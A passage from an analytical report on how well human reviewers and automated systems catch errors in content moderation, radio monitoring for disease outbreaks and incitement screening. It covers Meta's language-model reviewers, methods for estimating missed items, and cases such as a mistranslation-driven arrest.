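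Green is still right to demand evidence, despite both replies. Hotline staff in Pennsylvania can catch some errors, but this doesn't show that moderators with a quota can. A person who is there to explain decisions shouldn't count as a safeguard against wrong ones. An operator who relies on reviewers for safety should be able to say how many errors those reviewers miss.

### Meta's replacement of reviewers

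Meta is now testing the opposite approach on a large scale by giving review work to language models. It had handed them about half of its review requests by June 2026 and aimed to automate at least 90% for some types of violation by the end of the year, according to the Financial Times, as cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026).

When Meta (2026) announced the change in March, it said it would deploy the new systems only after they had consistently outperformed its existing methods. In early tests, one system found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams while making over 60% fewer mistakes. Another detected stolen accounts from a combination of changes, such as a new location and a new password, that each looked harmless to a reviewer. These results are plausible because software can compare many signals at once.

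The results are less informative about incitement or political speech. Meta also said the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas earlier coverage was about 80 languages, but it gave no error rates for those languages. The co-chairs of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's decisions, asked Meta to publish its tests and show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues saw possible benefits for neglected languages but said AI still struggled with sarcasm and coded language.

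Meta later reported that its software made 13% fewer mistakes than people. That figure is an average, so the software could still be much less accurate than people in some languages. For example, people might make 80 mistakes on English posts and 20 on posts in other languages. Software that made 56 and 31 on the same posts would make 13% fewer mistakes overall, but 55% more outside English.

The figure also depends on who decides what counts as a mistake. Meta says that before deployment it compares the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. Reviewers' standards can change. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), measured nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributed to better training and working methods for the reviewers who label the samples. Meta now plans to use AI to help with this measurement. If similar models enforce the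 rules and label the samples, mistakes they share may not appear in the figures.

The same report states that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of content in late 2025. This is a share of everything users posted, not of what Meta removed. Users posted hundreds of billions of items in a quarter. If Meta wrongly removed 0.05% of 200 billion items, that would be 100 million wrongful removals.

Harrison Dupré reports that the employees who complained to the Guardian about errors of nuance also described "skeleton teams", some with only half or two-thirds of their former staff. One employee tried to contact teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. These accounts are good evidence that some mistakes have become harder to correct. But a few unnamed employees can't establish how often the software is wrong, and they may be inclined to notice its failures because their colleagues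 have lost their jobs.

Errors during the autumn elections are also hard to interpret. Wallace reports two cases. In Brazil, President Lula's campaign complained that Meta's translation tool had changed a comment calling his opponent a "future prisoner" to say "future president". In the United States, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings protest movement for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Meta first blamed unusually high activity, then said the next day that its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. Neither case clearly involved a language model doing a moderator's job, so they show the harm of automated mistakes at a bad moment but not whether the new reviewers are worse than the old ones. Meta told Brazil's electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts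 within two hours.

### What do the European figures show?

EU law requires large platforms to publish counts of removals and appeals. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers January to June 2025, before the shift to language models, so it provides a baseline. These are some of its figures for posts and other unpaid content, with the percentages worked out from Meta's counts:

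| Reason for removal | Items removed | Removed by automation | Complaints | Restored, as a share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 94% | 396,344 | 55% |
| Dangerous individuals and organisations | 511,211 | 71% | 86,075 | 41% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% | 197,216 | 12% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% | 120,055 | 16% |
| All reasons | 23,800,120 | 81% | 2,253,559 | 35% |

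People still made most of the removals for violence and incitement, the category closest to what hate-speech monitors look for. Complaints succeeded more often in the two categories where software made most of the removals. This may be because software made more mistakes, or because mistakes about nudity are easier to recognise on appeal than mistakes about hatred, on which reviewers often disagree.

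The 35% isn't the error rate for all removals, because users complained about fewer than one in ten, and those who did probably had better cases than those who didn't. Humans had made some of the removal decisions that users complained about.

Meta's automation overturn rate, the share of automated actions that the company later reversed, comes closer to measuring the software's accuracy. It was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. For Facebook posts, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with 10.7% in English, 18.5% in German and 23.1% in Italian. Meta calls the measure a rough guide, because some reversals do not correct errors and some errors are never reversed. The low rate for Slovenian could mean that the software classifies Slovenian posts accurately, or that few Slovenian speakers appeal. The rate also excludes harmful posts that the software left up.

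Appeals to other bodies have similar limits. The European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that EU users appealed. From April 2025 to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes with platforms, disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could review the content. That figure covers only people who cared enough to take a dispute outside the platform, and others may have struggled to complain at all. Meta has promised to make its complaint system easier to use, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA*.

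Meta reported about 5,900 moderators for the EU in its figures for the first half of 2026, down from about 7,700 in March, according to Social Media Today. If reversals also fall, that could mean fewer mistakes or fewer people available to correct them. To find out which, Meta could have reviewers who speak each language judge a random sample of decisions without seeing what the software or the original moderator decided, then publish the results by language.

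### Which review designs help?

Reviewers who judge an item before seeing the machine's answer are less likely to copy it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos gave 199 people AI advice on making meals healthier. Some saw the advice immediately. Others had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it, and they followed wrong advice less often but liked these designs less. People who enjoy thinking hard benefited most.

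A monitoring team could hide the category, score and explanation until the reviewer has recorded what the speaker said and meant. The reviewer would still know that the software had flagged the clip. Mixing in some unflagged clips would weaken that hint, but reviewers would have more to listen to. The extra listening is probably worthwhile when a flag could lead to an arrest or the loss of a station's licence, but not for a daily summary of what callers discuss.

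Hearing the audio gives the reviewer evidence that is independent of the transcript. In the Kenyan radio test, a native speaker who listened to 100 clips from the best recogniser found that 48 did not contain a keyword. No published experiment seems to have tested how many of these a reviewer would have caught by reading alone. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task unaided. A button that plays the clip from the right second should therefore help more than a longer written explanation, if the reviewer speaks the language.

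A second reviewer catches many of the first one's misses. Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues tested this in a 2020 trial in which 280 people screened summaries of medical studies for relevance, a task much like screening news for outbreaks. Single reviewers missed 13% of the relevant studies, and pairs missed 3%. But because one vote was enough to keep a study, pairs excluded 69% of the irrelevant ones, compared with 79% for single reviewers.

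The second reviewer must not see the first one's answer, because it could influence them just as a machine's label would. ACLED's later reviewers are not independent, because they check a record that a colleague has already written. Having two people check every clip would take the example service 35 hours of reviewing a day instead of 17. The service could instead give the second reviewer only the rejected clips that the software had scored highest, which are likely to include most of the wrongly rejected ones.

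Planted test items show how many errors reviewers miss. Airport security staff see fake weapons that software inserts into X-ray images of real bags. A monitoring team could plant old recordings of real outbreak reports to measure misses, and transcripts with deliberate mistakes to measure automation bias. If reviewers catch all of 60 planted clips, the team can be 95% confident that the reviewers miss fewer than about 5% of similar clips. Reviewers may do worse on real clips if the planted ones are easier or recognisable.

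Test items can also counter the prevalence effect. In a 2007 study, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards. At the example service, making a tenth of the whole queue relevant would require planting about 130 clips a day, which would add just over an hour of listening. A short practice session at the start of each shift would take less time. Any clips planted in the live queue need a hidden label so that they can be removed before someone calls a district health office about an old outbreak.

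## How can an operator find out what the software missed?

Reviewers who check only flagged clips learn the software's precision but nothing about its recall. In the 100,000-clip example, the queue holds 2,088 clips, 90 of them relevant. The software missed 10 other relevant clips, so its recall is 90%. If it had missed 910, the reviewers would have seen the same queue, but recall would have been 9%.

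Even experienced people estimate recall badly. In 1985 David Blair and M. E. Maron studied lawyers searching a large collection of documents by keyword. The lawyers believed they were finding at least 75% of the relevant documents but were finding about 20%, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026).

To measure recall, an operator has to find relevant items without relying on the software's flags. People can listen to everything for a limited time or check a random sample of what the software didn't flag. The operator can also compare the software's results with a list of known events or with a second system's results.

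### Listening to everything for a limited time

The Ugandan radio team tested its software this way on a campaign song. The charity Save the Children launched its Every Last Child campaign in Uganda in July 2016, and the team trained software to count how often stations played the campaign's song. An analyst then listened to the broadcasts during a test period and noted every play.

| Station | Plays the analyst heard | Plays the software detected | Misses | False alarms |
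|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega FM, Gulu | 30 | 21 | 9 | 0 |
| Capital FM, Kampala | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 34 | 23 | 11 | 0 |

Precision was 100% and recall was 68%. Because the sample had only 34 plays, the software's long-run recall could be anywhere from about 50% to just over 80%. To find out whether weak reception caused some of the misses, as Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis suggest, the listener needs a separate radio with good reception, because a person can't recognise a song in a recording that is mostly static either.

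Every play of a song is the same recording, so software can match the sound without interpreting the words. Recall for talk about cholera would probably be lower than 68%, but the song test doesn't measure how much lower. The listener's own count would also be less certain, because a listener can always recognize the right song but may not be sure whether a caller's vague complaint of stomach illness is relevant.

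Full listening works best for things that come up often. In the 100,000-clip example, only one clip in 1,000 is relevant. Someone listening for an eight-hour shift would hear 960 clips of 30 seconds each, and on average only about one would be relevant. Listening to the whole day's clips would take 833 hours.

An operator could hear more relevant calls per hour by listening during a known outbreak. But callers may say "cholera" openly by then, and the software may do worse on the earlier, vaguer complaints. Listeners also miss things. Ahmadia and colleagues cite research in which human reviewers missed 20% to 75% of relevant documents.

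### Sampling the unflagged clips

A random sample can cover every station and every hour at a much lower cost. Suppose reviewers check 3,000 of the 97,912 unflagged clips, which takes 25 hours, and find nothing relevant. The software may still have missed some relevant clips, but the rule of three puts an upper limit on their share. If a random sample of n clips contains no relevant ones, the operator can be 95% confident that less than about 3/n of the unflagged clips are relevant. If the share were higher, a sample with no relevant clips would turn up less than 5% of the time.

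Here the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which is about 98 missed clips out of 97,912. Recall could therefore be as low as 90 ÷ (90 + 98), or 48%.

| Relevant clips in the sample of 3,000 | Chance of this result if the software missed 10 | Estimated misses | Estimated recall | Recall could be as low as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 0 | 100% | 48% |
| 1 | 23% | 33 | 73% | 37% |
| 2 | 3% | 65 | 58% | 30% |

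The software in the example has a recall of 90%, but after 25 hours of listening, the operator usually still could not rule out a recall as low as 50%. To show that recall was at least 80%, reviewers would have to check about 13,000 clips and find no relevant ones. This would take 109 hours, and because the software missed 10 relevant clips, reviewers would get that result only about one time in four.

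Reviewers find more misses if they concentrate on clips that scored just below the threshold. Suppose that 8 of the 10 missed clips are among the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged ones. If reviewers check a random 1,500 of those and a random 1,500 of the other 92,912, they will find 2.4 misses on average, compared with 0.3 if they check 3,000 chosen at random from all the unflagged clips. To estimate the total, the operator counts each miss found among the high-scoring clips as 3.3 misses (5,000 ÷ 1,500) and each miss found among the others as 62 (92,912 ÷ 1,500).

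The weights keep the estimate right on average even if the scores are poor. But if reviewers checked 1,500 low-scoring clips and found no misses, there could still be 186 among the low-scoring clips they didn't check. One of them could easily be a threat in slang that is new to the software.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing company Pinterest takes weighted samples every day. An item is more likely to enter the sample if many people saw it or if the company's safety software gave it a high risk score, but unflagged items can enter too. Using the risk scores made violating items 6 to 11 times as common in the samples.

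Pinterest has a language model label a sample of 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy, at about 5% of the cost of human labels, and people check some of its work. The company uses these samples to estimate how often users see banned content. An operator could calculate recall from such a sample by noting which of the violating items its software had flagged. The result would depend on the accuracy of the labels, and a language model that doesn't know the local slang will mark a threat the software missed as harmless.

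### How lawyers check what they discard

Lawyers face the same problem when they have to hand over the relevant documents in a lawsuit. A collection may contain millions of pages, so they let software discard most of it and then have people read a sample of the discards. They call the share of relevant documents among the discards "elusion".

Low elusion does not guarantee high recall. Ahmadia and colleagues give the example of 500,000 documents, of which about 10,000 are relevant. Lawyers read 1,500 of the 491,500 documents the software discarded and find 10 relevant ones. Elusion is 0.67%, but that implies about 3,290 missed relevant documents and a recall of 67%. Because the estimate depends on 10 documents, recall could be from 41% to 83%. The true range is wider, since the 10,000 is also an estimate.

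The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023) recommends reading 6,000 of the documents that a keyword search excluded and 400 of those it kept. If a kind of document makes up one in 2,000 of the excluded documents, a sample of 6,000 will almost always include at least one. In the radio example, only about one unflagged clip in 9,800 is relevant, so a sample of 6,000 would contain no relevant clips about half the time. According to the protocol's guidelines, when relevant documents are extremely rare, even the largest affordable sample may be too small, and lawyers will need other evidence.

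The guidelines also ask lawyers to consider how important the missed documents are, and a health authority should do the same with missed clips.

Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that people read the sample without knowing what the software decided about each document. Afterwards they can look at the disagreements, change their own decisions if they find a mistake, and log every change. A monitoring team could hide the software's decisions by mixing flagged and unflagged clips in one list.

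ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the software's discards can make recall look too high, because human reviewers also reject relevant documents. In the earlier example, reviewers wrongly rejected 18 of the 90 relevant clips that the software flagged. An operator who sampled only unflagged clips would count those 18 as found and estimate recall at about 90%, but the recall of the software and reviewers together was 72%.

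Misses also take much less time to find among the rejected clips. Reviewers rejected 1,976 clips, and about one in 110 was relevant. A colleague who spent two and a half hours replaying 300 of them would find two or three relevant ones.

### Comparing with a list of known events

Health authorities can often avoid most of this listening. If the ministry has a list of last year's confirmed cholera outbreaks, the operator can check whether and when the system flagged each one. For each missed outbreak, the operator can find out whether the software never received the broadcast, transcribed it wrongly or failed to flag it, or whether a reviewer rejected it.

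This measures recall for events instead of clips, and events are usually what a health authority cares about. If 20 callers mention the same outbreak, the software can miss 19 of them and still find the outbreak. But the calls may have something in common that makes the software miss them all, such as a local name for the disease.

The meta-analysis *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention* combined studies of this kind. Overall, monitoring systems detected 91% of the outbreaks, with a margin of error from 73% to 97%. The rate for Ebola was only about 30%. Results varied so much between studies that an operator can't assume the average applies to its own system.

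To find out what the software missed, an operator needs a list of events from a source that doesn't rely on the same media. *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection* (Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge, 2022) compared reports from media-based systems with actual seasonal influenza epidemics in 24 countries. Influenza is a convenient test because it comes back regularly, but it is an easier test than a new disease because journalists and software already have a name for it.

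Official lists are also incomplete. For *Dissemination of information in event-based surveillance, a case study of Avian Influenza*, two epidemiologists read news reports and checked each reported outbreak against a database run by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. They labelled events they couldn't match "non-official". Such an event could be a false rumour or a real outbreak that no government had reported.

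If outbreaks that governments overlook are also less likely to reach the news, recall measured against the list will be too high. An operator who compares too early may also mistake a real event for a false alarm, since Kim and colleagues found eight events before WHO listed them.

### Comparing two systems

Where no list exists, an operator can estimate how much two systems have both missed from the overlap between their results. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking how many animals in a second catch have marks. Hendrix and Salehyan (2015), in *No News Is Good News*, proposed using the method to estimate how many events news sources fail to report.

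Suppose the service's software finds 90 relevant clips and a second system finds 60, of which 54 are the same. The first system has found 54 of the second system's 60 clips, or 90%. If that rate holds for all relevant clips, there are 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100 of them, and both systems together missed four. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* gives a version of the formula that works better with small numbers:

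estimated total = (found by A + 1) × (found by B + 1) ÷ (found by both + 1) − 1

Here it also gives 100.

The method assumes that clips missed by one system are no harder than the rest for the other to find, which is often false. Suppose there are 150 relevant clips, but the recogniser garbled 50 of them and both systems search its transcripts. The estimates from the overlap would still be 100 clips and 90% recall, while actual recall would be 60%. A keyword filter and a language model that read the same transcript are therefore a poor pair. The filter would be better paired with software that matches words by sound, or with volunteers who report what they hear.

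Using more than two sources helps reveal such links, and *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* cites advice to use at least three. Zens and Sigman (2026), in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, used four: international organisations, governments, charities and the media. Their statistical model allowed for links between these sources, such as journalists' reliance on government press releases.

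The sources recorded 1,562 deadly incidents from 2014 to 2025, and the model estimated a true total of 2,200 to 2,591, so the records covered 60% to 71% of incidents. Incidents with fewer deaths were more likely to go unrecorded. The media reported only 30% of the recorded incidents. That figure may be too low, because staff who already knew about an incident from one source may not have noted every other source that reported it.

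### Correcting totals for known errors

Some users only need a total, such as how many clips discussed cholera this month. If they know the software's recall and false alarm rate, they can correct its count without checking each clip. Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published the formula in 1978, for medical screening tests:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false alarm rate)

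In the example, the software flags 2.088% of clips, its recall is 90% and its false alarm rate is 2%. The true share is 0.088% ÷ 88% = 0.1%, or 100 clips, which is correct. But a tiny error in the false alarm rate ruins the answer:

| False alarm rate used in the formula | Estimated relevant clips |
|---|---|
| 1.9% | 213 |
| 2.0% | 100 |
| 2.1% | −14 |

The estimate turns negative whenever the flagged share is lower than the assumed false alarm rate (*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability*, 2024). To measure the false alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points, reviewers would have to check about 75,000 irrelevant clips, three-quarters of the day's total.

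The formula works much better for common subjects. If 30% of clips were relevant, using a false alarm rate of 2.1% instead of 2% would change the estimate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The formula also needs software that is reasonably good at the task. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the result becomes unstable when recall is only slightly higher than the false alarm rate, because the formula divides by the difference between the two, which is then close to zero.

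A newer method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't require anyone to estimate recall or the false alarm rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine machine labels for a large collection with human labels for a small random sample. For a simple percentage, the calculation is:

corrected share = machine's share in the collection − (machine's share in the sample − people's share in the sample)

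Suppose an agency has 10,000 clips about refugees and wants to know how many are complaints about land. A language model labels 30% of them as complaints. Reviewers then check another 500 clips chosen at random and label 26% as complaints, while the model labels 32% of the same 500 as complaints. The model overstates the share in this sample by six points, so the agency subtracts six points from the original 30% to get a corrected figure of 24%.

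If the model and the reviewers disagreed on 50 of the 500 clips, the margin of error would be about 2.9 points, compared with 3.8 for the reviewers' labels alone. Reviewers would have to label about 900 clips to match that margin without the model. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large samples this method gives more precise estimates than the Rogan–Gladen formula.

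Adding the software's labels can still make the estimate less precise when relevant items are rare. Suppose reviewers label 3,000 clips drawn at random from all 100,000 of the day's clips. The operator could estimate the number of relevant clips from the reviewers' labels alone, with a margin of error of about 113 clips. Adding the software's labels would widen the margin to about 500, because nearly all of its flags are false alarms.

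*PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem with a version that adjusts the weight given to the machine's labels. Here it would give them about 4% of their full weight, almost ignoring them. An operator looking for rare events should have people check every flagged clip and a sample of the rest.

### How often to check again

A recall estimate applies only to the software, subjects and stations that the operator tested. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend testing again whenever the instructions or the underlying model change, or when the collection changes substantially. For a monitoring service, a substantial change would include a new language or a disease with a new name.

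Pinterest requires its language model to pass a test on expert-labelled items at every update. Dobi and colleagues consider this essential because recall differed by ten percentage points or more between the models they compared. People also label part of each day's sample. If a weekly figure moves unexpectedly, staff rerun the labelling on the same items and have experts check the items that affected the result most.

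A small team can spread its checks out by listening to 100 unflagged clips a day, which takes 50 minutes and covers 3,000 clips a month. Over a year, reviewers would hear 36,500 clips and find about four of the example software's misses. That is enough for a rough estimate of recall, but the misses turn up far too slowly to show that recall fell last week.

Cheaper checks can catch some failures sooner. A daily count of clips from each station shows when a receiver has stopped working. Running a stored set of relevant clips through each new version of the software shows whether it still finds what the old version found. The stored set won't show that the software misses a new slang word for the disease, so the team has to keep adding recent clips, including ones the software missed.

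The definition of relevance changes too. If a health authority decides to include suspected poisonings, estimated recall may fall even though the software works as well as before. After such a change, Pinterest applies the new policy to some of its old samples so that it can compare figures from before and after. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) also describes continuous checks on the labels behind those figures.

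## When is automation good enough for high-stakes decisions?

Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on what people do with the output and whether they can undo a mistake. Suppose a caller complains about a dirty collar and the speech recogniser writes "cholera". If the clip adds one to a monthly count of health complaints, the mistake hardly matters. If a health officer rings the nearest clinic, the call wastes ten minutes. If the ministry announces an outbreak, traders lose customers and families may leave the area. If police arrest the caller for spreading panic, the caller spends a night in a cell because of a transcription error.

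The three-way cost rule handles this by assigning a cost to each kind of mistake. Operators rarely publish such costs, but some publish procedures that set out who must examine an item and what they must establish before anyone takes the next step.

### Trend charts

A chart can be useful even when many clips are misclassified, but the errors can distort the trend. Suppose an agency searches 10,000 clips a month for complaints about land, using software that finds 90% of the complaints and wrongly flags 2% of the other clips. In May there are 100 complaints, and the software counts 288 clips, of which 90 are real complaints and 198 are false alarms. In June there are 200 complaints, and it counts 376. The chart shows a 31% rise when complaints have actually doubled.

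Errors that change over time do more harm. If an update halved the false alarm rate in June, the software would count 278, and the chart would show a slight fall. The agency can correct and republish a chart, but it can't always reverse the budget decisions that followed. It needs people to label a random sample of clips from each period, though not to check every clip.

Such a chart would not measure public opinion even if every label were correct. Only about 8% of Somalis used Facebook when Hidalgo-Sanchis studied it, and most users were probably young men in towns. Callers to Ugandan radio were probably mostly outspoken men who could afford the airtime.

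Before a project starts, UN Global Pulse assesses its risks, harms and benefits, and drops it if the risks outweigh the benefits. Staff also anonymise the material as far as possible and promise not to re-identify anyone. A trend chart works without names, and removing them makes it harder for someone to turn the data into a list of suspects later. However, the assessment covers the project as a whole and does not set a limit on the errors in a chart.

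### Prompts to look further

When a flag only prompts someone to look further, a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm, because an officer can close a false query after a phone call.

UKHSA accepts weak evidence at this stage. Its scientists log reports of unexplained illness or death before any laboratory has found a cause, because the first reports of COVID-19, Ebola in West Africa and Zika in the Americas were of this kind. They then assess whether each incident is unusual, involves unexpected deaths or spread across borders, or could disrupt travel or trade. They also consider whether the country can contain it and whether someone may have released the disease deliberately. They may keep monitoring an incident even if it doesn't meet these criteria.

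For a formal risk assessment, the scientists combine the probability that the infection will reach people in the UK with its likely impact, and add expert opinion. No step has a numerical pass mark for either the software or the scientists. Judgement is hard to avoid because nobody can calculate how often an unknown disease appears in a local newspaper. But an agency can still publish how many reports it logged, escalated and confirmed, as South Korea's did.

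Software could send some of these prompts without a reviewer, for instance by texting a duty officer at night. How well this works depends on precision. An officer might put up with four false alerts for every real one, but would soon switch the phone off if only one alert in 25 were real, as with the Ugandan system.

### Public warnings and emergency aid

A false alarm does much more harm once the public acts on it, and a correction may come too late. In January 2018, officials in Hawaii took 38 minutes to correct a mistaken missile alert sent to people's phones. Aid is easier to redirect, but a medical team sent to the wrong district can't help in the right one until it gets back.

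WHO has to seek verification from the government concerned before acting on unofficial reports, so a government can slow a warning. The International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs how countries report outbreaks, still allow WHO to share what it knows with other countries if that government turns down its offer to work together and the risk is serious enough.

UKHSA adapts what it shares to the audience. Its scientists alert other parts of government, share information informally with colleagues who ask, and publish a summary of the outbreaks they are monitoring, mainly for health professionals. Specialists can prepare for an unconfirmed outbreak, while a public announcement can wait for better evidence.

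### How much delay is worth accepting?

An outbreak can grow while people check a signal. If cases double every three days, a two-day wait means about 59% more cases by the time the response begins. Two days is realistic, since the median German signal took that long to get from the board into a report.

Without software, nobody would hear or read most of the material. A health ministry with two analysts can't afford to have people listen carefully to 60 radio stations, so it has to rely on automated alerts. It may be better off with an imperfect alert on Saturday night than a checked one on Monday.

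PAHO (2025) offers some evidence that faster monitoring helps. It compared how 17 countries in the Americas reported health threats before and in the year after their staff trained on EIOS:

| Use of EIOS after training | Events that national authorities reported first | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 73% before, 89% after | 14 days before, 11 after |
| Moderate | 35% before, 75% after | 27 days before, 19 after |
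| Occasional, as needed | 94% before, 100% after | 13 days before, 7 after |
| Minimal | 80% before, 74% after | Not given |
| None | 50% before, 33% after | Not given |

The countries chose how much to use EIOS, so those that used it may also have been improving their surveillance in other ways. Occasional users cut their reporting time more than frequent users did, which suggests that EIOS was not the only cause. People in these countries still assessed what EIOS collected, so the figures support giving analysts better software but don't show what would happen if software issued warnings without human review.

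The main objection to acting faster is that false warnings make people ignore true ones. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. Disease warnings may work differently, and research on this "cry wolf" effect has given mixed results. But the risk is serious enough that a ministry should weigh it before issuing a warning.

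False warnings can also put people in danger. In September 2017, a listener in central Uganda suggested on air that unscreened animals entering refugee settlements had caused an anthrax outbreak. A community leader in the north called a South Sudanese ethnic group a security threat, according to Hidalgo-Sanchis. A monitoring team would rightly mark both clips as relevant. If the government then repeated either claim in a warning, the claim would seem more credible and could provoke attacks on refugees.

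An operator can avoid much of this dilemma by taking cheap, reversible steps first. Software can alert the district officer immediately, the officer can ring a clinic, and the ministry can send test kits while it waits for an answer. The ministry can also issue boil-water advice early, because this does little harm if there is no cholera. It should have stronger evidence before it names a settlement as the source of an outbreak or closes a market.

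The same approach suits security staff. If peacekeepers hear a possible threat on the radio, they can reroute a patrol before anyone has checked the translation, but they should not detain the speaker on the same evidence.

### Which parts of incitement can software judge?

Action against a named person needs the most checking. Someone can lose their account, visa or freedom over a false alarm, and time spent in detention can't be given back. Missing someone who is organising an attack can also be terrible. But police who are unsure often have options short of arrest, such as investigating further, warning the likely victims or protecting a building.

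The Rabat Plan of Action, which UN-convened experts adopted in Morocco in 2012, sets a high bar for treating speech as criminal incitement. Its test has six parts:

| Part | Question | How software could help |
|---|---|---|
| Context | What was happening between the groups at the time? | Collect recent local reports of violence |
| Speaker | How much influence does the speaker have over the audience? | Identify well-known speakers, but probably not a village elder |
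| Intent | Did the speaker mean to incite people? | Find the speaker's earlier statements |
| Content and form | How direct and provocative was the speech? | Detect explicit threats and slurs |
| Extent | How many people did it reach, and how often? | Count broadcasts, shares and repeats |
| Likelihood | Was it reasonably probable that harm would follow, and how soon? | Find similar past cases, though there may be few |

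A typical hate speech classifier addresses only the fourth part, and performs poorly on it when the speaker uses sarcasm or local slang. Extent is the easiest part to automate because it mostly involves counting, and intent is probably the hardest. The Rabat Plan requires more than carelessness, so someone who repeats a slur to condemn it should not face prosecution, even if a classifier flags the clip with high confidence.

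A current language model could draft answers to all six questions if an investigator gave it the broadcast, the speaker's history and local news. This could save a lawyer a lot of time, but the draft might read just as smoothly if crucial evidence were missing, so the lawyer would need to see the source for each answer.

The Rabat Plan also distinguishes between criminal speech, speech that may justify a civil claim or an administrative penalty, and speech that is lawful but worrying. A monitoring team could use similar categories in its database. A single "hate speech" tag may be enough for a researcher, but with only that tag, police could too easily treat lawful remarks as crimes.

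### The "good morning" arrest

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker on suspicion of incitement over a mistranslated Facebook post, according to Magid (2017), in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*. He had posted a photo of himself smiling beside a bulldozer at the Israeli settlement in the West Bank where he worked, and had written "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated this as "hurt them". The two phrases differ by only one letter in colloquial Arabic.

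The police took the bulldozer as a sign that he was planning an attack, because attackers had used such vehicles before. They discovered the mistake while interrogating him and let him go. According to Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017), the police confirmed that the arrest was a mistake but would neither confirm nor deny Haaretz's report that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post beforehand.

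The photo may have made the officers more confident, but it was not independent evidence, because a bulldozer on a building site looks threatening only to someone who already believes the translation. An Arabic speaker could have read the caption in seconds. Translation software has improved since 2017, so this error is less likely now. But any police force that can arrest someone without reading the original post could make a similar one.

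### How does the US government screen social media?

The United States checks the social media of many visa applicants and migrants, and its agencies use AI for some of the work. The State Department started with certain student applicants in March 2025. By June it was telling all student and exchange applicants to make their profiles public, and in December it announced it would add H-1B skilled workers. This account comes from *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, by government lawyers Clayton and Jude (2026).

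In August 2026, *US to vet social media of foreign journalists applying for visas* (Lewis, 2026) described a reported memo that extended the social media checks on visa applicants to foreign journalists and some Canadian and Mexican workers. By October, the government had expanded the checks to journalists and some professionals, according to *US expands social media checks for visas* (IANS, 2026).

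US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), decides applications for benefits such as work permits, asylum and citizenship. It completed 12,502 individual social media checks in the 2025 fiscal year. In September 2025, DHS proposed collecting account names from about 3.5 million applicants a year, according to Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute that opposed the plan. If software screened all of them and wrongly flagged 1%, it would produce about 35,000 false alarms a year, nearly three times the number of checks USCIS completed.

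The rules require people to make some of the decisions. In a March 2025 cable, the State Department told consular officers that they could revoke a visa only on "particularized information" showing that the holder was ineligible under a specific law, and that suspicion was not enough. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), uses AI to search social media for security risks. According to DHS's *Open Source and Social Media Analysis*, an officer or analyst reviews and verifies the results, and CBP does not use them as the sole basis for action.

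A rule that machine output must not be the sole basis for a decision is a weak safeguard. The Israeli police could have satisfied it in 2017, because they had a photo as well as a machine translation. A stronger rule would require someone who reads the language to examine the original post, and would also require evidence that does not depend on the software's interpretation.

DHS has also used human review as a reason to apply fewer safeguards. According to Just Security, it classed some AI tools as having no impact on rights because a person checks the output. Just Security points out that the output may still feed into an investigation or prosecution. The people checking it may also defer to the software.

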